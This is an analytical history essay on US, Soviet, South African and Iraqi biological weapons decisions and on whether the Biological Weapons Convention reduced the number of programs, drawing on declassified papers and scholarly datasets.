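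The review began when Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for an immediate study because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programs to grow. *The September 11th Sourcebooks* (Wampler, 2001), an edited collection of declassified papers, includes his memorandum of 30 April to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May. He told the agencies to examine the threat from other countries, how useful the weapons were, how the United States would use them, and its testing, stockpiles and research. He also asked whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol.

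The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the papers.

The staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee for defense and foreign policy, condensed the study into ten pages for a meeting on 30 October. They concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility," because their effects were hard to predict and confine and they would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliation in kind would also come too late, because it would take time to notice an attack, prepare a reply and wait for the enemy to fall ill. The staff knew of no country that treated biological weapons as important to its security, though they admitted that intelligence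 on the subject was very limited.

The staff then described four choices. The United States could keep a full arsenal, keep only agents that incapacitate people, continue research for both attack and defense, or restrict itself to research for defense. They judged the political harm from a full arsenal "unacceptable" and the harm from the next two choices great, with little or no military gain to offset it. Laird's civilian staff recommended defensive research only, and the other agencies agreed, except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Somebody added that exception to the typed page by hand as "except JCS."

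The military's main argument was that the United States had to match Soviet capabilities. Nixon "rebuffed the generals' argument," according to *Defense*, a Time news report from the following week. So not everyone agreed that the weapons had little military use, and the dissenters were the people who would have had to fight with them. They may have had good military reasons, or they may have been protecting their own program.

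The science advisers sided with the civilians. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, reminded Kissinger that over the summer a panel of scientists had recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks. DuBridge agreed, and wanted wide publicity for the decision to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had also sent Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use.

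The National Security Council spent most of its 18 November meeting on chemical weapons, tear gas and the Geneva Protocol, which suggests that biological weapons were no longer the difficult question. A week later Nixon gave up all biological warfare, limited the program to defensive research and endorsed the aims of the British draft treaty. He chose the only one of the four options that would have allowed the United States to support that draft.

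### Why the United States kept its chemical weapons

The same review covered chemical weapons, but Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal ones and kept the arsenal. Chemical weapons had the same critics as biological ones, and the Geneva Protocol condemned the use of both in the same sentence. The staff thought a policy of using lethal chemicals first would be too damaging politically, but Laird's office recommended keeping enough of them to retaliate. If an enemy used gas, a reply in kind would force its troops into masks and protective clothing, which would slow them as much as the Americans. The Soviet chemical threat was also better established than the biological one.

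This comparison is probably the best evidence for Cross and Carus's argument. The president and his critics were the same in both cases, and the main difference was the military's ability to explain what the weapon was for. The comparison isn't perfect, because disease may also have seemed more repugnant than gas.

Officials deliberately kept the decisions on biological and chemical weapons separate. Laird had complained to his staff that the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" combined two separate programs. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded Nixon's orders, Kissinger told the government to stop using the phrase. Laird explained in December that the two kinds of weapon differed in their deterrent value and in the tactics of retaliation, and he mentioned the "potential humanitarian dividends" of naming them separately.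 One likely motive was to get credit for giving up biological weapons without creating pressure to give up chemical ones.

### The extension to toxins

Toxins are poisons made by living things, so they fall between biological and chemical weapons. Nixon's November statement had not mentioned them, and members of Congress noticed. Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff, recommended treating toxins as chemicals, which would have allowed the United States to keep them under the new policy. He thought the United States should then decide how much of the program to keep based on how useful toxins were compared with other chemical weapons and whether stockpiling them helped national security. *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, which ordered a separate review of toxins, includes a note to Kissinger that also records Guhin's view that the decision on toxins would affect the American position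 on international agreements.

The toxin program was small, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one item in it deserved further research. Nixon gave it up in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the introduction to an interview with Meselson, attributes the decision to Meselson alone. That is a large claim for one adviser. Meselson may have persuaded the White House, but he was asking it to give up something the military hardly valued. Keeping toxins on a technicality would also have undercut the pledge Nixon had just made in public.

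According to Wampler, the Central Intelligence Agency worked with the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick from 1952 to 1970 on biological agents for assassinations. Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the agency had kept a small stockpile in violation of Nixon's order. This was disobedience by one agency, so it tells us little about American policy. But it fits the exception that Cross and Carus make for covert killing, since the agency had a use for what it kept.

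### How much usefulness, criticism and fear of spread counted

Low utility cannot explain why the decision came in 1969. The weapons had been slow and unpredictable for as long as the United States had owned them, and it had had nuclear weapons as an alternative since 1945. But the government now faced new criticism for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American program, names this anger at home and abroad as a likely factor. The American ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled.

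Nixon also wanted the credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this, and he thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about."

On this evidence, criticism forced the government to review the weapons, and their low utility made them easy to give up. The norm still deserves some of the credit, because many of the critics objected on moral grounds and the staff counted the resulting political damage against every option except the one Nixon chose. The staff identified only one possible military gain that the government then declined. They thought incapacitating agents might offer an advantage if the United States used them first against a poorly equipped enemy who could not escalate. No agency wanted to keep that option, except possibly the Joint Chiefs. This small example of officials giving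 up something that might have been useful is the closest these papers come to supporting Bentley's theory.

The third motive was fear that hostile, poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap way to counter the American nuclear arsenal. The review in Issues in Science and Technology finds this plausible. It says Nixon meant to tell such countries that the weapons were not worth the effort, and that this message was "misleading" because secret American field trials had shown how many people the weapons could kill.

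If that was the plan, American officials were trying to persuade other governments that the weapons were less useful than they had thought, and what looks like a universal judgment may partly reflect their success. But the staff gave the same low verdict in a top secret paper not intended for foreign governments, so the judgment was not just a way to persuade them. Their ten-page summary doesn't list the fear of spread among its reasons. That fear probably mattered less than usefulness or criticism, although it may have influenced people who did not write it down.

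### Whether the weapons have strategic value

The main evidence against the view that biological weapons had little military use is a series of field trials the United States ran on land and at sea in the 1960s. Some officials took the results as proof that the weapons could work on a strategic scale, meaning against whole populations. Meselson, who opposed these weapons, wrote after the anthrax letters of 2001 that the United States and the Soviet Union had both prepared for biological war across entire continents. Preparations on that scale suggest that neither government considered the weapons worthless.

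This can be reconciled with the 1969 review. The staff did not deny that biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. They classed lethal biological agents as strategic weapons for use against populations, and they doubted that the United States needed another way to do what its nuclear arsenal could already do. Their conclusion therefore depended partly on America's having nuclear weapons. A country without them could accept everything the staff wrote about the killing power of biological weapons and still reach a different view of their worth.

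The political scientist Susan Martin argued in a 2002 article that biological weapons, which she called "the real military revolution," could serve weaker states as a strategic deterrent. Because they are cheap and can threaten an enemy's population, they might do for such states some of what nuclear weapons do for the great powers.

Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, agrees that the weapons matter strategically but disagrees about how. He thinks they favor the attacker, since attacking is easier and cheaper than defending and surprise is not hard to achieve. This would make them attractive to governments that want to overturn the existing order. He does not think they deter the way nuclear weapons do, partly because a state has to keep its program secret. One reason for the secrecy is that an enemy with good intelligence can prepare its defenses.

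Cross and Carus share Koblentz's doubts about biological weapons as a deterrent but disagree with him about their use in attack. They consider the weapons' military effectiveness unproven, and they think COVID-19 has made contagious agents even less attractive by showing that nobody can control where they spread. The historical record so far supports their view, since the aggressive governments that worry Koblentz have almost never used biological weapons in war. But Cross and Carus concede that most decisions about these programs remain hidden, so they are inferring governments' reasoning from their actions.

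If Cross and Carus are right about attack as well as deterrence, few governments were ever tempted by biological weapons, and the ban had little to restrain. On Koblentz's view, more governments were tempted, including those least likely to respect the ban, so there was more for it to restrain.

### A weapon nobody can show

Usefulness and the norm are not independent explanations for why states gave up biological weapons. Cross and Carus cite two drawbacks of the weapons, that they cannot serve as an open deterrent and that they bring no prestige. Both drawbacks exist at least partly because possession is illegal and widely condemned.

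A norm against using a weapon leaves it some value as a threat, which a ban on possession takes away. In 1969, for example, the United States could openly keep a chemical arsenal and hope to deter an attack, even though the Geneva Protocol condemned the use of gas.

A ban on possession also interferes with ordinary military work. An army gets to know a weapon by exercising with it, writing doctrine for it and planning its use with allies, and it can do none of this openly with an illegal weapon. Commanders then have little reason to rely on it. Cross and Carus are right that the effectiveness of biological weapons is unproven, but the ban is one reason nobody has been able to prove it.

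Their definition of the decision makes the two explanations even harder to separate. They list the political damage from violating norms among the things a government weighs before starting a program. If utility accounts for that damage, it already includes the norm's effect, and the claim that low utility explains restraint is close to true by definition.

The American record helps separate the weapons' inherent lack of military value from the effect of the ban, because in 1969 no treaty stopped the United States from possessing biological weapons. It had a large program that it did not deny having, and it had tested the weapons extensively. Its officials still saw little use for them, because their biology made them unpredictable and slow to act, and the nuclear arsenal made them redundant. None of these reasons depended on a ban, so biological weapons were already of little use to a nuclear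 power before the BWC. The ban is likely to have reduced their usefulness more for states without nuclear weapons, which might otherwise have used an open biological arsenal to deter stronger enemies. Redundancy with nuclear weapons also cannot explain those states' restraint.

Cross and Carus accept part of this, writing that the almost universal wish to hide these programs suggests that "international norms and agreements are important influences on perceptions" of the weapons. They still think utility matters more. They argue that the norms have arguably come under more challenge in recent years, yet the number of known programs has not risen, so something other than the norms must be holding states back. But they also conclude that the norms remain intact, so the recent record can't show what states would do without them. They also think that intelligence services are largely unable to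 detect small covert programs, which makes the absence of new ones hard to confirm.

Cross and Carus believe the norms have survived mainly because the weapons are not very useful, and the 1969 papers give some support to this. The prospect of political damage was enough to defeat the Joint Chiefs over biological weapons, which almost nobody else in the government valued, but not enough to make the government give up its chemical arsenal, for which the Pentagon could describe a use. A government that expected a great deal from biological weapons would face similar political damage, and it might accept that damage or try to avoid it by keeping the program secret.

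## The case that determined violators were not constrained

The Soviet Union kept its program secret. Some Soviet defense officials were saying that biological weapons were of little use at about the time American officials reached the same conclusion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reports that in the late 1960s these officials complained that the program was not "solving problems" and that the country didn't need it now that its nuclear forces were growing. The leadership instead approved a huge expansion and then signed a treaty forbidding it.

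Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet program comes from Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg's book *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012). They spent about ten years on it and interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Russia keeps the official archives closed, and the scientists, who had worked on the civilian side of the program, lacked the clearance to learn how the leaders made their decisions. The evidence is therefore much stronger on what the Soviet Union built than on why it did so.

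### A program that grew as the treaty took shape

In congressional committee testimony titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) points out that the text Moscow and Washington agreed on in 1971 left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. At the end of that year, the Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved an expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program.

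If Leitenberg's date is right, the leaders knew when they approved the expansion that the treaty would forbid it and that nobody would inspect. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. If it came early in that range, the leaders made it before agreeing to any treaty on biological weapons.

A top secret Soviet edict of 1971 made military biotechnology a high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organization that looked civilian but answered to the military. The General Staff, which directed the armed forces, replaced the directorate that had run the old program with a new one to run its successor. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The country already had a large civilian biotechnology industry, which gave Biopreparat a believable reason to exist.

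Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar figure of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to start mass production if a major war with the United States seemed likely, which means much of the violation was readiness to make weapons rather than stocks of them.

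Estimates of the Soviet program's staff are less certain. The bookseller Akademika quotes a review of the 2012 history that mentions as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, but it is unclear whether this means the peak workforce or everyone who ever worked in the program. Either way, the program was probably far larger than the American one, which had about 3,000 people at its peak.

### Who knew, and what outsiders missed

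Very few Soviet officials knew about the program. Zilinskas says the authorities classified it more highly than the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. Between 1990 and 1993 a team of American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners and analysts about military strategy and published the results in two volumes, neither of which contains the word "biological."

Brezhnev left military questions to the defense ministry. One senior general recalled Brezhnev trembling when an exercise required him to make a decision about nuclear weapons. But Mikhail Gorbachev certainly knew about the biological program. Politburo papers that Leitenberg cites show the leadership discussing it in November 1986, under the label "Special Problems," more than two years before Pasechnik's defection. They considered a proposal to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else, which would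 have removed the most incriminating evidence without ending the violation. Gorbachev later denied to American and British leaders that the program existed.

Western governments misjudged the Soviet program for most of its existence. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describe American intelligence on it as thin before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the ban after an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but outsiders did not learn the program's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

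Over the same period, Americans overestimated Soviet chemical weapons, partly because Moscow wanted them to. Zilinskas describes a Soviet effort to make its forces look more advanced than they were. Harold Brown, the American defense secretary from 1977 to 1981, expected the Soviet Union to use chemical weapons even if NATO did not. A senior Soviet strategist later said that the Soviets had regarded them as a secondary weapon, for retaliation only. Washington therefore worried about chemical weapons, which were legal to own, while underestimating the illegal biological arsenal.

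### Why the leaders went ahead

Nobody outside Russia has seen a record of the discussions that led to the decision. Historians rely on interviews, memoirs and some party papers from much later, and their explanations combine documented events with guesses about what people believed.

One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had stopped its biological weapons program. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that his tour was superficial. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists about their work in secret laboratories, and all of them had attended briefings where KGB officers said the American program was continuing. These facts are reasonably well documented, but Soviet officials may not have believed what they said.

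Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the Soviet intelligence services must have seen reports showing that the American program had ended. They may not have passed these on, and Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. The planners may therefore have sincerely believed that the American program continued, even though the people briefing them knew it had ended. This is plausible, but it rests on conjecture about who read the reports.

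Zilinskas is sometimes more certain than his evidence justifies. He writes that two articles about possible American genetic weapons had "undoubtedly" reached the general in charge of the Soviet program. One appeared in an American army journal in 1970, and Soviet officers could well have taken it for official policy, since publishing such an article in their own country would have signaled approval from above. But the other appeared in 1977, years after the decision he uses it to help explain.

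The American government may have encouraged the disbelief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's renunciation in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive program was continuing. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

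The deception operation is documented, but its effect is not. According to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the operation "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He also noted that the party papers do not mention it, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and are poor evidence about what persuaded anyone in 1971. The two judgments are compatible, because false reports could have enlarged one part of a program that the leaders would have approved anyway.

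There is better evidence that influential people wanted the program for their own reasons. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the state had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers in the early 1970s, apparently saw weapons as the quickest way to get money to catch up. He supposedly said the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas admits the remark may be apocryphal.

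Nearly all the former weapons scientists named Ovchinnikov as the man who had won over the leadership. Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 calling for a long and expensive effort like the one that had produced Soviet nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum and knew of it only from friends at the Academy of Sciences. A recent director of Ovchinnikov's old institute gave these accounts some support when he praised Ovchinnikov for persuading the country's leaders to act, though he described the aim as "biosecurity."

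Ovchinnikov's main ally in the armed forces was Yefim Smirnov, a general and military doctor who had directed the biological program since 1954. Smirnov faced resistance from the officials who thought the program was useless. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov and Ovchinnikov overcame it by warning that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. The General Staff was inclined to copy almost any new American military technology, so it was probably receptive to the warning. The two men fit the pattern of scientific lobbying that Cross and Carus found in other countries.

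The purpose of the Soviet weapons is still unclear. Many of the scientists thought the target was China, with which the Soviet Union had fought a border conflict in 1969. Leitenberg thinks it must have been China and Europe, since the known weapons could not have reached most of the United States. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may also have wanted to reassure critics at home while he improved relations with Washington. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue massive military programs, though nobody has shown that he had biological weapons in mind.

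Zilinskas also lists the high chance of keeping the program secret among the factors behind the decision. No available document shows the leaders discussing the risk of discovery, but the inference is reasonable because the country was closed to most outsiders and the treaty had no inspections. A low risk of detection explains why the leaders thought they could cheat, but not why they wanted the weapons. Inspections might have deterred them, or might only have led them to hide the work more carefully.

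### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and was therefore bound by it when its military began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological program, in 1981. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran the program partly through front companies. It is unclear whether officials considered the treaty when they decided to start. The use of front companies suggests they knew they had something to hide, but they would have had reasons for secrecy even without a treaty, because the country was under a United Nations arms embargo and its security forces wanted poisons for covert killings. The ban may have affected how officials ran the program, but it evidently did not stop them from starting it.

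Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after the Gulf War. Until then, the general law of treaties required Iraq, as a signatory, not to defeat the treaty's purpose, a much weaker duty than those of a party. According to the foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), UN inspectors confirmed in 1995 that Iraq had run a covert program since 1974 and had produced and stockpiled large quantities of weapons between 1988 and 1991. Iraq therefore began the program within about two years of signing, before the treaty was in force.

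McCauley and Payne recount that Iraq disguised its biological weapons work as pharmaceutical research, and they treat this, like the Soviet program, as evasion of the treaty's limits. That overstates the legal breach, because Iraq had not yet ratified the treaty and so was not fully bound by it. Its leaders may have delayed ratifying because they took the ban seriously enough to avoid committing to it, or they may have given it no thought. The second seems more likely, because the same government violated the Geneva Protocol by using poison gas against Iran in the 1980s.

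### Whether the ban helped the cheaters

A harsher criticism is that an unverified ban is worse than none, because it protects dishonest governments while disarming their honest rivals. A government that cheats keeps the weapons, specialists and ability to reply in kind that governments that comply give up. It also looks respectable, and can claim that its laboratories do the defensive research that the treaty allows.

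Zilinskas's account of Soviet thinking fits this criticism. He argues that the program appealed to the military because it promised powerful weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against, and that secrecy let Moscow appear to comply. He adds that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack. The treaty could have contributed to this by making them feel safer than they were, although American intelligence on the Soviet program was already thin before the treaty.

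The argument that Soviet leaders expected to exploit American honesty works only if they knew that the United States had disarmed. If they believed what the KGB was telling its scientists, they thought they were keeping up with a hidden American program, and the ban offered them no special advantage. Some officials may have believed that the United States had disarmed while others believed the KGB's account.

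The treaty also did not create the Soviet program or disarm the United States. The Soviet military leadership ordered an offensive program in a secret 1928 decree, and in 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that if enemies used gas or germs, his forces were "fully prepared" to use them too. Nothing suggests that Moscow would have closed the program if nobody had proposed a treaty. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons and was already destroying them when the treaty opened for signature. The treaty did make this decision harder to reverse, which was a real disadvantage if the country ever needed the weapons again.

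The United States probably did not need biological weapons to deter a Soviet biological attack, since it could have retaliated with nuclear or chemical weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a historical review, suggests that deterrence and technical limits may help explain why nobody has used biological weapons on a mass scale in the past century. If that is right, the Soviet Union gained less from cheating than the size of its program implies. This offers less reassurance to BWC members that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, since they had no comparable way to retaliate.

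Secrecy may also have made the Soviet weapons less useful, since it ruled out open deterrence and kept most military planners from knowing that the weapons existed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could describe only two of the weapons in their history, and Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, finds it hard to believe that such a massive program produced so little. The short list of known weapons, like the thin evidence of a battlefield doctrine, may only reflect how much Russia still hides, and the army could have had detailed plans that no historian has seen.

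Some of this secrecy had causes other than the ban. In 1938, when possession was legal, Soviet leaders considered Voroshilov's speech a serious indiscretion because they wanted people to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. If Zilinskas is right that the program was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons because it would soon be illegal, the ban did add to the secrecy. It made the program harder to run and perhaps made the weapons harder to use, but the program still grew into the largest in history.

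### The suspicion that remains

McCauley and Payne fear that the taboo could tempt a frightened government to attack first, though they do not claim that the ban disarmed honest states. They worry about states that may well be honest but cannot prove it, because their defensive laboratories could also serve a weapons program. As these capabilities spread, governments stop asking who could make the weapons and instead judge who would want to, by such things as a rival's form of government, its religion or its supposed links to terrorists.

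McCauley and Payne argue that striking first becomes more tempting because a biological attack may be hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation. They connect this reasoning to President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy, which endorsed preventive action "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where an enemy would attack. The United States invaded Iraq the following year. McCauley and Payne also accuse the U.S. government of a double standard, because it publicly denounced hostile states but raised its suspicions about some other states only in private.

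McCauley and Payne think America's own defensive research adds to the problem. The FBI concluded that one person was behind the anthrax letters of 2001. If he worked in the American defensive program, they infer, such a program can produce deadly weapons. Other governments cannot easily tell what secret American laboratories are doing and may respond with secret research of their own. An unverified ban can therefore leave states suspicious of one another even when all of them obey it.

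They propose keeping the taboo and adding inspections. They draw on proposals from industry experts and former weapons inspectors for teams that would compare a site with its plans, question the staff and follow up anything odd. They argue that even if this cost billions of dollars, it would be cheap compared with a preventive war or a biological attack.

This is a good argument for a verified ban over an unverified one, but it does not show that states would be safer with no ban. Without the BWC, the same laboratories would exist and governments could openly use them to make weapons, which would do little to reduce other states' fears. McCauley and Payne may also expect too much of inspections. UN inspectors worked in Iraq until shortly before the 2003 invasion, and their presence did not persuade the US government that it could safely wait.

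### How far the Soviet case reaches

The Soviet case proves that a great power could violate an unverified ban for about 17 years and on an enormous scale. The party leadership approved the violation and a later leader knowingly allowed it to continue, so it was not the work of a rogue agency. The case counts against claims that the norm restrained all states or that a secret of this size was bound to come out quickly.

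The Soviet case does not prove that the ban had no effect on other states. Few governments had a comparable industry in which to hide a weapons program, or a veto over any Security Council investigation. Soviet leaders also had a program more than forty years old, which General Smirnov defended and a prominent scientist wanted to expand. Most governments would have had to break the law to start a program from nothing. Giving up would have been easier for a minister who proposed one than it was for Smirnov, and the Soviet case does not show how often the ban was the reason such proposals were dropped.

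## Whether fewer states pursued biological weapons because of the ban

If the ban led ministers to drop proposals for new programs, fewer programs should have started after 1975 than before, and treaty members should have started fewer than non-members. Several scholars have compiled lists of programs that allow a rough check, but new programs became rarer after the treaty on one list and far more common on another.

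### How many programs there have been

In 2017, eight years before his article with Glenn Cross, Seth Carus reviewed 44 states that had been suspected of having biological weapons programs. He concluded that 18 had never had a program, three had only considered one, and the other 23 had, probably had or possibly had one at some time in the previous century.

*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) traces these grades to Elisa Harris, an arms control analyst who in 1989 sorted suspects into known, probable, possible and doubtful. The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of a program or how close it came to a usable weapon, and a "possible" program may never have existed. So 23 is a generous reading of the evidence, though it can't include programs that nobody suspected.

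Carus estimated that the number of programs active at one time peaked at possibly eight, in 1990. The later article by Cross and Carus puts the peak at ten, in the late 1970s. They say their figures draw on published and unpublished research, but they don't explain the change. Their new total of about two dozen countries is almost the same as the old one, so they probably didn't find a group of previously unknown programs. More likely, they changed some dates or added one or two small assassination programs of the kind Cross has studied since. Outsiders can't check this while part of the research is unpublished.

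The political scientist Biejan Poor Toulabi counts fewer states in a separate dataset he built for his doctoral thesis in Amsterdam. He classifies a state as having pursued biological weapons if it started a program meant to produce them, and as having possessed them if it decided to produce and stockpile them. For 1946 to 2010, he lists ten states that pursued them and six that possessed them. Five are on both lists, so the total is eleven states. He could not establish whether China had done either.

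His dates put the peak even earlier. Counting the programs active each year gives seven in the mid-1960s and four in 1973. The count rises to six in the late 1970s and again from 1985 to 1991, then stays at four from 1994.

How much of the decline in biological weapons programs the treaty can explain depends on when the number of programs peaked. If it peaked in the mid-1960s, the main decline came before the treaty and needs another explanation. If it peaked in the late 1970s, programs started to disappear soon after the treaty took effect, as its defenders would hope. If it peaked in 1990, programs kept spreading for fifteen years under the ban.

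### How accusations became data

The longest modern list comes from a 2014 article by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, who recorded 16 states as pursuing biological weapons and 11 as possessing them between 1945 and 2000. Where sources disagreed, they preferred American government claims because officials presumably had intelligence to support them. Poor Toulabi traced their citations and found that many led to the same few official statements, which journalists and researchers had repeated until they looked like established fact.

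For Bulgaria, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam, Horowitz and Narang relied mainly or entirely on a table from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. Its compilers had only noted which countries appeared in earlier reports, and they warned that the table was "in no way to be considered authoritative." The table gave no dates, but Horowitz and Narang recorded all four states as pursuing biological weapons from 1988 to 1993.

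Poor Toulabi removed those four and five others: Algeria, Iran, Libya, Syria and Taiwan. Horowitz and Narang had dated all nine to 1975 or later. They counted three states that began to seek biological weapons between 1946 and 1974, and ten between 1975 and 2000. Poor Toulabi counted five between 1946 and 1974, and only three between 1975 and 2010. Whether new programs became more or less common after the ban therefore depends on whether nine doubtful accusations are counted.

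American officials had encouraged the idea of a surge. By the 1980s they were warning that as many as two dozen states had or were seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that more would follow. Their figures were often imprecise. In 1989 the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told senators that about 20 states could make militarily significant amounts of chemical agents, but that only five or six had a large stockpile. Later that year an assistant secretary of state said that 22 nations had chemical weapons "ready for use." Within days he and his deputy were saying that the same 22 either had such weapons or might be able to get them.

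Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated biological weapons programs. British and American experts who went to Libya after 2003 found that its long-suspected program did not exist, while the same agencies had badly underestimated the Soviet one. Poor Toulabi's corrections are persuasive case by case, but his method could miss a real program. He relied on open sources when they conflicted with government claims he couldn't verify, and a researcher who did the same in 1985 might well have left out the Soviet Union.

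This probably biases his list in the treaty's favor. A party that runs a program is breaking the law, so it has more reason to hide the program than a non-party does, and the program is more likely to be missing from a list limited to cases with good evidence. Horowitz and Narang's list has the opposite bias, because the United States had political reasons to accuse its adversaries. Their list left out Israel, a friend of the United States, and Poor Toulabi added it.

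The number of states with offensive programs today is no easier to establish. Cross and Carus write that the American government, in its April 2025 compliance report, said Russia and North Korea had such programs. It also judged that Iran still intended to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes, and raised concerns about Chinese activities. Cross and Carus consider the total historically low even if Iran and China are counted.

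Compliance reports mainly cover whether states have kept the agreements they made, so the omission of Israel, which has never joined the treaty, is weak evidence that it has no biological weapons program. Poor Toulabi lists Israel and Egypt as still having active programs in 2010, whereas Cross and Carus think the accusations against both are credible but out of date. Estimates of the number of states with programs today range from two to six.

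### When programs started and stopped

The timing of each program relative to the treaty is more informative than the totals. The program dates below come from Poor Toulabi, and "after 2010" means he considered the program still active when his data ended.

| State | Program active | Bound by the BWC | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Before 1946 to 1956 | 1975 | Stopped, then joined |
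| France | 1948–1967 | 1984 | Stopped, then joined |
| Canada | 1942–1969 | 1972 ratification, in force 1975 | Stopped, then joined |
| United States | Before 1946 to 1972 | 1975 | Stopped, then joined |
| Soviet Union/Russia | Before 1946 to after 2010 | 1975 | Joined with a program running |
| North Korea | 1964 to after 2010 | 1987 | Joined with a program running |
| South Africa | 1981–1993 | 1975 | Joined, then started |
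| Iraq | 1974–1978 and 1985–1991 | 1991 (signed 1972) | Started twice as a signatory; joined after defeat in war |
| Egypt | 1958 to after 2010 | Never (signed 1972) | Started before signing |
| Israel | 1948 to after 2010 | Never | Stayed out |
| Rhodesia | 1976–1979 | Never (Zimbabwe joined in 1990) | Started and stopped outside the treaty |

Joining the treaty did not lead any state on this list to close its program soon afterward. Britain, France, Canada and the United States had all stopped before they joined. South Africa stopped 18 years after ratifying, as white minority rule was ending, and Iraq's second program ended with its defeat in the Gulf War. Poor Toulabi concludes that the treaty's adoption and entry into force did not directly lead any state to give up biological weapons, but he thinks it plausible that the treaty helped keep others from starting programs.

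However, a treaty can influence governments before it exists, and this effect can't be seen in the dates when states joined. Canada is the best example. In the 1960s its government worried about the publicity if Canadians learned of its part in offensive research. By 1969 it had publicly committed itself to outlawing biological weapons, talks on a ban were under way, and public opposition was growing. Then Nixon renounced the American program, with which Canada's was closely linked. Any of these could have been enough to turn Canada away from offensive research, but at least two of them, the public commitment and the talks, concern the prospect of a ban.

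The table also contains direct evidence of the selection effect. The Soviet Union, North Korea, Egypt, Iraq and Israel had programs when the treaty entered into force, but only the Soviet Union became a party that year. The other four either did not sign or signed without ratifying, so almost all the early members had no program to give up.

But their reluctance also suggests that the promise mattered somewhat to them. If making an uninspected promise had no drawbacks, all four could have made it and then broken it, as Moscow did. They may have feared embarrassment if they were caught, or wanted to keep the option of building biological weapons. Egypt and Israel also had disputes over nuclear weapons and regional security that could have kept them out of the treaty, whatever they thought of biological weapons.

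The record of new programs gives the treaty's defenders their strongest support. More than 180 states have joined, and South Africa is the only one on this list that began a program afterwards. The other two programs begun since 1975 were in Rhodesia and Iraq, which were not members at the time. The number of nonmembers was much smaller by the 1980s.

The overall decline, from five starts in the 29 years before 1975 to three in the 36 years from then on, is less impressive because it could easily be luck. If starts came at random at a steady rate, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in four. Dividing the periods at 1972 instead, when the treaty opened for signature, also makes the drop smaller, because Iraq's first program moves to the later period and leaves four starts on each side. The growing number of states helps the treaty's case, however. The United Nations had 144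 members in 1975 and 192 in 2010, and far more of them had the laboratories and trained biologists that a program needs, so the rate per capable state must have fallen further than the overall rate.

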